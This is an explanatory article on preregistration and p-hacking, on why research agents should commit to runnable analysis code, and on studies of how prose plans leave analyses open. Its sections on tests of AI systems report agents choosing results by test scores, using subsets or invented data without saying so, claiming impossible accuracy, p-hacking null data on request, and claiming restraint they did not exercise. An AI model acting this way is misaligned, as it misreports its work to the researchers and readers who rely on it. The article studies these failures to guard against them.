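# Preregistering automated experiments with runnable analysis code instead of prose plans

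## What is preregistration, and why is it asked of AI research agents?

Preregistration means fixing a study's hypotheses and planned analyses in a dated record before anyone has seen the results. Researchers usually post the record to an independent registry so that readers can compare the plan with the later paper. Medicine adopted the practice first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry for clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychology and neighbouring fields adopted it later, after a run of failed replications. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites the best-known count, made by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015. Of the original psychology studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeat studies found one.

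Some methodologists now want the same commitment from research agents, meaning AI systems that design, run, analyse or report experiments with little human help. Their argument starts with a statistical problem that long predates AI.

### How a flexible analysis produces false findings

Many studies rely on a significance test. The researcher starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and computes a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, many fields call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold, written α, is also the false-positive rate the researcher accepts, which is how often the analysis reports an effect when there is none. For example, if a researcher chooses a single test in advance and runs it on a drug that has no effect, the result will be significant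 about 5% of the time.

With several tests the rate climbs. Suppose a researcher runs k independent tests and no effect exists in any of them. Each test stays below significance with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k

Suppose a researcher predicts that a drug will "improve health" and then measures five unrelated health outcomes. If the drug has no effect and α is 0.05, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With twenty outcomes it is 64%. If the paper mentions only the outcome that worked, readers can't tell its p-value from the result of a single planned test. A researcher who admits to twenty tests can correct for them, for instance by dividing the threshold by twenty. But the correction requires an honest count, and Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018)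 point out in *The Preregistration Revolution* that even a full count can be insufficient, because the data may have influenced which tests the researcher chose to run.

Like extra outcomes, decisions about when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude, which variables to control for and which groups to compare can give researchers extra tries at a significant result. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom when the plan leaves them open and they can change the result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated four of them. They generated thousands of random samples containing no effect, with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one version of the analysis reached p < 0.05.

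| What the simulated researcher could choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

None of these choices would look odd in a published paper. The 9.5% is lower than the 14.3% the formula gives for three independent tests, because tests on overlapping data tend to succeed or fail together. For real analyses, the formula gives a rough estimate that is usually too high.

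P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives the wanted result, then reporting that one. One case is Cornell's Food and Brand Lab under Brian Wansink, whose findings about plate sizes and cartoon stickers influenced public policy. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, recount how investigators found that the lab had repeatedly sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen papers, and Wansink resigned. Researchers can also raise the risk of false positives without intending to. A researcher might look at the data, decide that one analysis is more sensible than another and run only that one, but different data might have led them to choose a different test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this the garden of forking paths.

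Preregistration deals with the problem by separating confirmatory from exploratory analysis. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher tests a hypothesis with a method chosen before the outcome was known, and the p-value keeps its ordinary meaning. In exploratory analysis, the researcher searches the data for ideas, and a p-value from the search does not carry the usual guarantee. Science needs both, but presenting an exploratory result as a confirmatory one does harm, and researchers can easily do so in good faith because people misremember what they predicted. Nosek and colleagues considered the theoretical case for preregistration strong but wrote that experimental evidence of its benefit for reproducibility was still insufficient.

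### What an agent changes

A research agent typically starts with a folder of data and a question, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The agent writes code, fits some preliminary models, revises them after seeing the output and reports an estimate. More ambitious systems, often called AI scientists, also propose the hypothesis and write the paper. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

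An agent can produce an invalid p-value without bad intent. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent that could study either teenagers or adults notices that the estimated effect is larger among teenagers and reports on them. It describes the analysis accurately and implements the test correctly, but the p-value is still invalid in general because the agent used the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

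AI agents have lowered the price of trying another analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents each fit 100 candidate models before choosing one to report. A complete analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Vaccaro argues for preregistration because the risk of searching for a pleasing result grows when another attempt takes little time or money and the study has many defensible versions. Experiments on people can be designed in many ways, but recruitment, payment and ethics review slow down attempts to try them all. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are quick and inexpensive to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics limit the options. Neither constraint applies to experiments with AI agents. Vaccaro discusses studies in which language models replace human participants, where trying another configuration takes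 seconds and costs pennies. Her argument also applies to agents that conduct research when the experiment is computational or the data already exist. It is weaker when the agent must wait for a laboratory or a field trial, although reanalysing the finished data is still quick and inexpensive.

To show how much researchers' choices can vary, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine language models with three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each she computed an anchoring index, on which zero means no effect and typical human results lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative,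 which is a reverse anchoring effect, to above 1.0, which is stronger than people usually show. A researcher could select specifications from this set and report human-like anchoring in models from three different families, which would look like a robustness check.

Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really anchor. Some of the spread may be genuine rather than error, since models can differ and one question can be more susceptible than another. Of the six factors that make up the 2,430, only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis in the narrow sense. The other five belong to the design of the experiment, so a commitment that covered only the statistical test would leave them all open.

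A paper can omit any sign of such a search. It can report results from one model without mentioning the two others that the researcher tried, or print the final prompt and leave out dozens of drafts. Publishing the code afterwards lets anyone rerun the reported experiment, but it does not reveal the versions that the researcher abandoned.

In a 2023 paper on language models as simulated economic agents, Horton and colleagues wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro answers that preregistration must now supply the friction that cost used to, and notes that researchers register systematic reviews even though rereading published studies costs almost nothing. This is a sound reason to preregister, but it does less to address a practical problem that Thomas and colleagues raise. Preregistration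 ordinarily protects a study because the data do not exist yet, but a released language model is always available, so a researcher can run all the experiments first and then register the one with the best result. Vaccaro's template includes a history of pilot tests and a statement that data collection has not begun, but both depend on the researcher telling the truth.

### What tests of AI systems have found

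AI systems can quickly try many analyses and report the most favorable one, but the evidence on whether they do so varies with the system and, above all, with the instructions it is given.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. One of their tests examined how a system chooses which experiment to report. Machine-learning researchers fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data and keep the test data aside for a final measurement. Choosing between versions by their test scores is machine learning's counterpart of p-hacking. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments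 from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every score, and let the system's own selection mechanism pick one. Then they reversed the test scores, left the other scores unchanged, and let it pick again. They ran 200 trials in each condition.

| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory, true scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, true scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
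|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

An unbiased selection mechanism would have chosen much the same candidates both times, but the AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in almost half the trials once that candidate had the best test score. Nobody had asked for a flattering result, but the designers had given the mechanism access to the test scores.

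Luo and colleagues found no case of either system training on test data or deliberately choosing flattering metrics, but they did find arbitrary choices of benchmark. Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a selection, whatever the order of the list. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the best previous scores: 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when those scores were hidden. Both systems sometimes ran on a subset of the data, or on data they had made up, without mentioning it in the paper. In three runs The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where Luo and colleagues had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest result could not have exceeded 80% or 70%. Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence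 about current models. The flaw in the selection mechanism comes from the system design, and a stronger model alone would not remove it.

Asher and colleagues (2026) studied two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose estimates depended on how the request was worded. According to Miao and colleagues, who summarise this work together with a related study, standard instructions and even instructions that leaned towards a particular answer moved the estimates only modestly. Explicit prompting did produce inflated estimates of the kind p-hacking yields, but Miao and colleagues describe this as jailbreaking, meaning wording that gets a model past its refusals. Thomas and colleagues cite both Asher's group and Luo's for the claim that AI scientists p-hack frequently and without human direction. Luo's selection test supports that claim, but Asher's results, as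 Miao and colleagues summarise them, look more like compliance under pressure.

Miao and colleagues then showed that much subtler prompting is enough to shift agents' findings. They gave agents running on Claude Code a one-paragraph belief, for example that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Across 160 runs on four disputed questions, agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different findings. On the immigration question, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% of the gap among human research teams that had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained after the experimenters shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. Because each agent had to work through 100 models, the study gives better evidence of how an agent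 chooses among many models than of whether it would try that many unprompted.

Gunsilius and colleagues reported the highest rates in November 2026. They gave four frontier agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. By the formula above, about 15 and 41 independent tries, respectively, would produce those rates. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but the corrected values still weren't valid because the data had already influenced which tests the agents counted.

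Asking an agent for a compelling result encourages it to search through analyses, and a narrower request might have led to fewer false positives. Behaviour on real data varied. Asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same specification every time. In another application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, so an agent's statement that it restrained its search is poor evidence that it did.

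Reviewers who see only the finished paper catch little of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw, including selective reporting, in sets of projects where half contained the flaw. It was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code as well, although it still raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the analyses by Miao's agents with opposite beliefs, and a majority of human experts cleared 78% of a sample of 40. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, from December 2026, describes a benchmark of 135 AI-generated papers in which 114 had integrity defects of some kind. This also points to the limits of checking only the final manuscript, although the count is not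 a rate of p-hacking.

### Prose or code

If review comes too late, the remaining option is to settle the analysis before the agent sees the results. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that a fully specified analysis would remove this source of selection, but they object that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that few people work that way.

Fixing the quantity to be estimated does not fully specify an analysis. When Miao and colleagues fixed it in advance for every agent in a further test, the gap between the opposing camps was similar, because the agents still had enough other decisions to make that they could estimate the same quantity in different ways. A preregistration in ordinary language, here called a prose plan, usually names the target quantity and several of those decisions, but somebody still has to turn the text into an analysis after the data arrive.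 An agent can produce many versions in an afternoon, each arguably faithful to the text. Since the agent has to write executable code anyway, it could write the code first and register that, which is called a code preregistration. Whether it matters if the commitment is prose or code depends first on how many different analyses a prose plan allows.

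## How much freedom does a prose plan leave?

Suppose a research agent is testing whether filtering low-quality text out of the training data improves a small language model's accuracy. The agent trains the model several times on filtered text and several times on unfiltered text, using the same set of random starting points for both, and scores every trained model on a few sets of test questions. Before the experiment, it registers a prose plan whose only line about the analysis is "compare accuracy, excluding failed runs".

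That line leaves at least four decisions to whoever writes the code.

| Decision | Readings that fit the plan | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What is a failed run? | It crashed; it crashed or its training error shot up; it scored no better than guessing | 3 |
| Which saved copy of the model (checkpoint) to score? | The last one; the one with the best validation accuracy | 2 |
| Which significance test? | A t-test on the two groups of runs; a t-test on pairs of runs with the same starting point; a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels | 3 |
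| How to average accuracy? | Over all questions; within each question set first, then across the sets | 2 |

Every combination is a fair reading of the plan, so the agent can choose from 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 pipelines, where a pipeline is all the computing steps from raw data to reported result.

These choices can reverse a finding. Suppose one question set has 900 questions and another has 100, and filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 62% on the large set but lowers it from 50% to 40% on the small one. Over all 1,000 questions, accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points. If the agent instead gives the two sets equal weight, accuracy falls by 4 points. The definition of a failed run can distort the finding even more, because one of the three readings depends on the result. An agent that discards every model scoring no better than guessing may discard exactly those runs in which filtering lowered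 accuracy.

If filtering had no effect and the 36 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84%. That figure counts significant results in either direction. An agent interested only in improvements would have a 2.5% chance of a false positive on each test and about a 60% chance of at least one across all 36.

The true rate is lower because all 36 pipelines use the same training runs and questions, so their results tend to agree. Some differ only in whether they drop one or two runs. If all 36 always agreed, the false-positive rate would stay at 5%. An agent that runs only one pipeline may still have chosen it after looking at the data, a problem known as the garden of forking paths.

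A careful researcher would write a longer plan than this one. Methodologists have measured, in real preregistrations, how much longer such plans are and how much they still leave open.

### What registered plans pin down

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, judged plans by three requirements. A plan is specific if it describes every phase of the research in detail, from the design to what the paper will report. It is precise if each part has only one interpretation. It is exhaustive if it also rules out departures, for instance by stating that the researchers will use no other method. In their example, a plan specifies only that the researchers will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, a standard questionnaire. The researchers can still drop some items, combine the answers in whatever way gives the best result and decide later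 what to do about missing answers.

By these standards, the filtering plan is not precise, because "failed runs" has three meanings, and not specific, because it omits checkpoints and averaging.

Bakker and colleagues randomly sampled two kinds of preregistration from the OSF, a website where researchers post plans and data. The unstructured form gave researchers little guidance, while the structured form had 26 questions and detailed instructions. The structured plans were entries in a competition with $1,000 prizes, and staff at the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF, checked each entry for completeness. The sample contained 53 plans of each kind, but one structured plan had been withdrawn, which left 52.

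Two coders scored each plan on 29 researcher degrees of freedom. A choice scored 0 if the plan did not restrict it, 1 if the plan restricted it partly, 2 if the text was specific and precise, and 3 if the text was also exhaustive. For example, to score 2 on outliers, a plan needed both an objective definition of an outlier and a reproducible way of dealing with it.

The median score was 0.57 for unstructured plans and 0.81 for structured ones, and the best plan in the sample reached only 1.47. Bakker and colleagues measured the difference between the forms with Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen structured plan outscores a randomly chosen unstructured one, minus the chance of the reverse. The value was 0.49, which is large by convention and means the structured plan scores higher roughly three times in four.

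Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the averages are somewhat harsh. A score of 3 required an explicit promise not to deviate, which many researchers would think unnecessary in a preregistration. On a few items, a plan could score only 0 or 3. Combining scores of 2 and 3 gives a fairer measure of how often a plan settled a choice.

| Choice | Settled in unstructured plans | Settled in structured plans |
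|---|---|---|
| Which of several measures of the outcome to use | 62% | 81% |
| Whom to include or exclude | 28% | 35% |
| Which statistical model to use | 23% | 33% |
| How to treat outliers | 9% | 23% |
| How to score the main outcome | 11% | 10% |
| What counts as support for the hypothesis | 2% | 10% |
| How to handle missing data | 0% | 6% |
| Which estimation method and software to use | 4% | 4% |

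Several of these rows match decisions in the filtering example. Even with 26 questions to answer, about two thirds of researchers left exclusions and the statistical model at least partly open, and nine in ten left open how they would score the outcome.

The structured form helped most with missing data and the criteria for drawing conclusions, both of which it had specific questions about. It had no questions about which software the researchers would use or what they would do if the data violated a test's assumptions, and those choices stayed open on both forms. A longer form could cover them, but only if its designers thought of the questions in advance. A script forces its author to make many of these choices, because it can't produce a result without some rule for each step, even if that rule is only the software's default. Some researchers who used the structured form attached analysis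 scripts, while nobody in the unstructured sample did.

The coders gave the same score in about 75% of cases, but they agreed on the number of hypotheses in a plan only 14% of the time. A sentence that names several outcomes might express one hypothesis about all of them or a separate hypothesis about each. This ambiguity weakens any correction for multiple testing that relies on a count of the tests. If two trained readers can't recover that count from the plan, the researcher can choose it after seeing which results would survive the correction.

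The comparison between the forms calls for caution. Researchers chose which one to use, so more careful people may have picked the structured form, and the coders could see which form they were reading. Almost nine in ten plans came from psychology, and all date from 2016 or earlier. The scores also describe only the text, and an ambiguous sentence does little harm if everybody reads it the same way. The next step is to find out what happens when several people turn the same text into code.

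### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) gave nine teams one day to rebuild the cohort (the group of patients) from the same published paper. That paper examined whether GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes drugs, are associated with fewer flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and the cohort consisted of patients who had started taking the drug. The researchers chose the paper partly because it described its methods thoroughly, with a flow chart of patient selection and a timeline. Each team included at least one informatics specialist and one epidemiologist or clinical expert. All the teams had the same software and the same lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so they could differ only in the logic they built from the text.

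For comparison, the organisers made a master version with the paper's original author. It had ten criteria for including or excluding patients, and the teams matched four of them on average.

The master cohort contained 6,196 patients, while the teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619. Ostropolets and colleagues measured each team's agreement with the master cohort as the number of patients in both cohorts divided by the number in either. Agreement ranged from 0% to 35.4%. Their reported median of 9.4% looks like an error, since it lies outside the interquartile range printed beside it. The nine values in *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2022), a presentation of the same experiment, have a median of 15.3%. The teams' cohorts overlapped just as little with one another, so the teams had not converged on a shared misreading. According to the presentation, all nine teams were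 confident that they had translated the paper correctly.

One criterion shows how they came apart. The paper required at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters "with T2D and CLRD", meaning type 2 diabetes and chronic lower respiratory disease, in the year before the patient started the drug. Either diagnoses or medication could serve as evidence. In the master version, the number of visits mattered only for the lung disease, and a single diabetes diagnosis was enough. The teams produced four other versions:

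- A record of medication could replace the visits for either disease.
- Each disease needed its own visits, and the day the patient started the drug did not count.
- Each disease needed its own visits, and that day did count.
- Both diseases had to appear in the same visits.

The teams also found three ways to implement the rule that patients must be adding the drug to an existing treatment. These two rules alone could be implemented in twelve combinations, even though the paper was selected for its clarity. All nine teams correctly implemented the simpler criteria that patients be over 17 and have a year of earlier records.

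Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a study's code as the authoritative account and the text as a guide to it. They reason that software can generate a description from code, whereas nobody can reliably write the code from a description. Their experiment supports the second claim, but it covered only one paper and lasted one working day. It also ended before anyone estimated the drug's effect, so very different cohorts might still have led to similar conclusions. No team received the original code, so the experiment could not measure how much having it would have helped.

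Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, randomly assigned teams to reproduce a study with or without its code. Eighty-five teams used the same survey data to try to reproduce the numbers in a 2014 study of whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. Of these, 39 had the paper and its code. The other 46 had a written account of the methods and were told the direction and significance of the results, but not the numerical results.

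| Outcome | With code | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| Results with the same sign and significance as the original | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Results within 1% of the original | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| Teams with at least 95% of their results within 1% | 61.5% | 6.5% |

Teams without the code usually reached the right conclusion, but their numbers were off by an average of 32%, compared with less than 1% for teams with it. Only 14 teams matched every number, and all of them had the code.

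The small gap in the table's first row is the most reassuring result in this literature for anyone worried that prose plans allow p-hacking. It is less reassuring when an agent can try many readings of a plan. About one in ten results in the description group had a different sign or fell on the other side of the significance threshold, even though these teams were trying to match the original. Someone who wanted a particular answer could try the possible readings and keep one that produced such a result.

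Breznau and colleagues then read the teams' code to see where the differences came from. They counted 29 mistakes, such as swapping two survey years, and 62 cases in which a team followed its own habits instead of the original researchers' procedure. For instance, the original study classed people "helping a family member" as part-time workers, but some teams classed them as unemployed and others as outside the labour force. Some teams deleted every respondent with any missing answer before they began, while others deleted respondents separately for each model. The software also mattered, because R and Stata, two common statistics programs, round a final 5 differently. Few researchers would think to mention these details in a prose plan, but every script implements some choice about each of them.

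The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of code perfectly. The teams with code also had the published figures to check their work against, which makes code look better. But these teams also had to rework the original script. Those using Stata wrote their own version based on it, and the rest translated it into another program. This introduced differences that running the script unchanged would have avoided. After Breznau and colleagues corrected the obvious mistakes, the share of exact matches in the code group rose from 76.9% to 84.6%.

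A larger limitation is that both experiments used descriptions of finished studies instead of preregistrations. Plans probably leave out more than methods sections do, because someone writing a plan has to foresee decisions that a methods section records after they were made with the data at hand. But a plan can also include more detail, because journals limit the length of methods sections. Settling the question would require giving several analysts the same preregistration and the same new data, then measuring how much their results differ.

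### AI analysts with the same instructions

Analysts who start with only a question have even more freedom. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), 71 human teams analysed one dataset on immigration and social policy. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% significantly positive. Neither the researchers' skills nor their existing beliefs explained the variation.

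Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with AI agents but fixed more in advance. Each agent received an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, as well as a dataset and a hypothesis. The agents decided how to clean the data, which variables to control for and what model to fit. One task used data on football referees from an earlier project in which 20 of 29 human teams had found significant bias against dark-skinned players. Its estimand was the adjusted difference between dark- and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card. Another task used data from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers. The third used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to the ideology they profess.

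Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs from four language models. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and rejected those with invalid methods or invented results, leaving 3,303. The agents' conclusions in these runs still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis, and in the television task even the direction of the estimated effect varied. The agents had controlled for different numbers of variables, used different regression methods, calculated standard errors differently and combined the election years in different ways. Instructing some agents to look for supporting evidence shifted their conclusions, but in the television task the p-values varied widely under every set of instructions.

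An agent with a fixed hypothesis and estimand is much like one working from a thin prose plan. Bertran and colleagues also tested a much more detailed text. They gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the football project and let them depart from it where they thought a change was justified. This time the estimates clustered around the human team's result, and the details the agents had to fill in themselves did not change the conclusion.

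So a prose plan can be detailed enough to settle most of the choices a script would, at least in this case. The case is favourable because the football dataset and its published results are well known. In pilot runs, some agents repeated the published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. The later runs went through an audit meant to catch this, but a familiar answer could still have influenced which choices looked reasonable. The test also used only one team's method.

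In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) found that language models can still produce different answers when given fairly detailed instructions. They used 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine twelve yearly files, identify people reappointed to the same position, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, run a regression of that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a graph. The instructions named the columns to keep, the order in which to sort them and the variables in the regression. Cui and Alexander tested six models with two prompt styles and four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

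Repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt and settings sometimes gave different regression slopes, and setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee identical results. Across the experiment, some slopes were positive and others negative. Most runs matched the human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but a few produced test statistics large enough to suggest one.

The models matched the human analyst least often in preparing the data and more often in the regression. They broke ties differently when sorting, which changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. About 1.5% of the records had no organisation, and some scripts kept these as a separate group while others dropped them. Some scripts left out entire files. Bakker and colleagues' scores suggest that preregistrations are weak in the same area, since the plans they scored settled the statistical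 model much more often than the treatment of missing data. A plan could specify the regression completely and still leave open which rows go into it.

The models dated from early 2026 or before, and each wrote its code without seeing any output. A current agent that checks its intermediate results would catch some of the failures, such as a missing file. It would be less likely to notice a problem with the records that had no organisation, because keeping them and dropping them both produce a plausible table.

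Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times and looking at the distribution of results. With a code preregistration, the agent may still write a different script each time, but the researcher registers one script before any results exist. This prevents anyone from choosing an interpretation of the plan based on its result, although the interpretation in the registered script may not be the best one.

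### Do prose plans reduce p-hacking in practice?

If prose plans leave this much open, preregistered studies might be p-hacked about as often as unregistered ones. To look for a difference in psychology, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched each of 193 studies that had earned a prize or a journal badge for preregistration with an unregistered study from the same year that shared many of its references. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group because p-hacking produces positive results.

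On average, 69% of the results in a preregistered study were positive, compared with 68% in an unregistered one. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies did look better planned. Of these, 55% used a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, compared with 23% of the unregistered ones, and their median sample was 216 people against 116.

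This is weaker evidence against preregistration than it first appears. In the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis. They had no such list for the unregistered studies, so they counted nearly every result not labelled as exploratory or as a check. Minor results come out positive less often than a paper's main finding, so this may have lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered group and hidden a real difference. Larger samples also detect more true effects, which could have raised the share in the preregistered group, although adjusting for sample size did not change the outcome. Researchers also decide for themselves whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

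Three earlier comparisons, reviewed by van den Akker and colleagues, had found a lower share of positive results in preregistered work: 64% against 79%, 48% against 66%, and 44% against 96%. All three included registered reports, a format in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. This also removes the effect of the journal's preference for positive findings, so the gaps can't be attributed to the plan alone. The widest gap came from the comparison that used only registered reports. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, also found a lower share of positive results in preregistered work. Of 26 studies that mentioned a preregistration, 80.8% reported a significant effect, compared with 97.1% of the 489 others. With so few preregistered studies, though, three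 more positive results among them would have closed most of the gap.

A plan also limits researchers only if they follow it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had no deviations from the registered analysis. One other paper reported all of its deviations, and nine reported none. Vague plans make this check harder, because a reader can't call something a deviation if the plan's wording allows it.

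Economics lets us separate registering an experiment from planning its analysis in detail. Economists can register with little more than a title, a question and a list of outcomes. Some also write a pre-analysis plan, which sets out how they will construct the variables and run the tests. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking tends to push too many results just past the threshold for significance, and this shows up in the overall distribution even when no single paper looks suspicious.

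Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the distributions for registered and unregistered studies, but registered studies with a complete pre-analysis plan were significantly less p-hacked. Their explanation is that many registrations have no such plan, or too little detail to restrict what researchers do once they have the data.

Economists who write a complete plan may also be more scrupulous in other ways, so the plan may not explain the whole result that Brodeur and colleagues found. But the result fits what Bakker and colleagues found when they scored the plans themselves, and it may help explain why studies that group all preregistrations together get mixed results. It is evidence for detailed plans in general, because Brodeur and colleagues compared complete plans with incomplete ones, and a complete plan can be written entirely in prose.

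## What does a preregistration made of runnable code contain?

In a code preregistration, researchers translate their analysis plan into code before the data exist. In *Reproducible Research in R*, Peikert, van Lissa and Brandmaier (2021) describe a complete procedure for this, which they named Preregistration as Code. The researcher registers a draft of the whole paper with the analysis code embedded in it, using made-up numbers in the results section until the real ones are available.

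### A draft paper with invented results

The draft is a dynamic document, a text file with pieces of code between the paragraphs. Each time the researcher produces a readable version, the code runs and inserts the resulting numbers, tables and graphs into the text, so nobody copies a result by hand. Peikert and colleagues recommend writing three functions for each hypothesis, where a function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an output.

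1. `simulate_data()` creates simulated data, meaning artificial data with the expected structure and a known true effect.
2. `planned_analysis()` takes a dataset and computes every result the paper needs.
3. `report_analysis()` takes those results and writes the results section, including its tables and figures.

Running the functions in that order produces a complete but fictitious results section. The researcher revises the first two until the analysis runs without errors and recovers the effect built into the simulated data, then deposits a dated copy that nobody can edit. Peikert and colleagues use Zenodo, a publicly funded archive.

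The deposit also includes the software, because a script that works on one computer may fail or give different numbers on another. Peikert and colleagues cite a check of 62 registered reports, 37 of which had analysis scripts available. The checkers could run 31 of those scripts without an error and reproduce the results of 21 articles. To avoid such failures, Peikert and colleagues use Docker to package the operating system, the statistics program and all its add-ons into a single file.

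When the real data arrive, one command rebuilds the paper. In the demonstration published by Peikert and colleagues, the code checks for a data file. If there is none, it simulates the data and prints a red warning that the results are not real. If the file exists, the same code analyses it, and the researcher only has to write the discussion. Peikert and colleagues tested whether women and men differ in Machiavellianism, using a public dataset they had not yet opened. Afterwards, they had to add code to convert the gender and questionnaire answers into the form their analysis required.

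Peikert and colleagues claim five advantages over an ordinary preregistration. The researcher writes one document instead of two, since the plan becomes the paper. Writing it forces the researcher to plan the study properly. The code removes the ambiguity of translating a prose plan into an analysis, and running it on simulated data exposes missing steps. The code can include decisions that depend on the data, as long as the researcher can express them as if-else rules. Version control stores every edit to a file, so each deviation from the plan is visible.

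The claims about ambiguity and deviations matter most for p-hacking. Peikert and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their values. An R user can call the built-in function for it, or convert the data to ranks and run a t-test on them. Both are valid, but the first assumes that the two groups vary equally and the second, by default, does not. A prose plan that names the test permits either. Deviations are also hard to spot in prose, because when the plan and the paper are worded differently, a reader can't tell whether the analysis changed or only its description. Comparing two versions of a script shows whether the analysis code changed, although the reader still has to judge whether a changed line matters. Peikert and colleagues support these arguments with one worked example and did not test whether the procedure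 reduces false positives.

Hardly any researchers were preregistering code in 2021. Peikert and colleagues skimmed the first 300 results of a Google Scholar search and found close to a dozen published articles that had registered a script of any kind, though this informal search must have missed some. They suspected the practice had not spread because it added an unusual extra step to a project, and they conceded their own version was still challenging. It requires several programming tools, excludes any step done by hand, and can't package much of the commercial software that researchers use.

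### Letting a computer apply the decision rule

A registered script can compute a p-value and still leave the researcher free to decide what it means for the hypothesis. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable* (Lakens and DeBruine, 2020) proposes also registering the rule for that decision, in a form a computer can apply.

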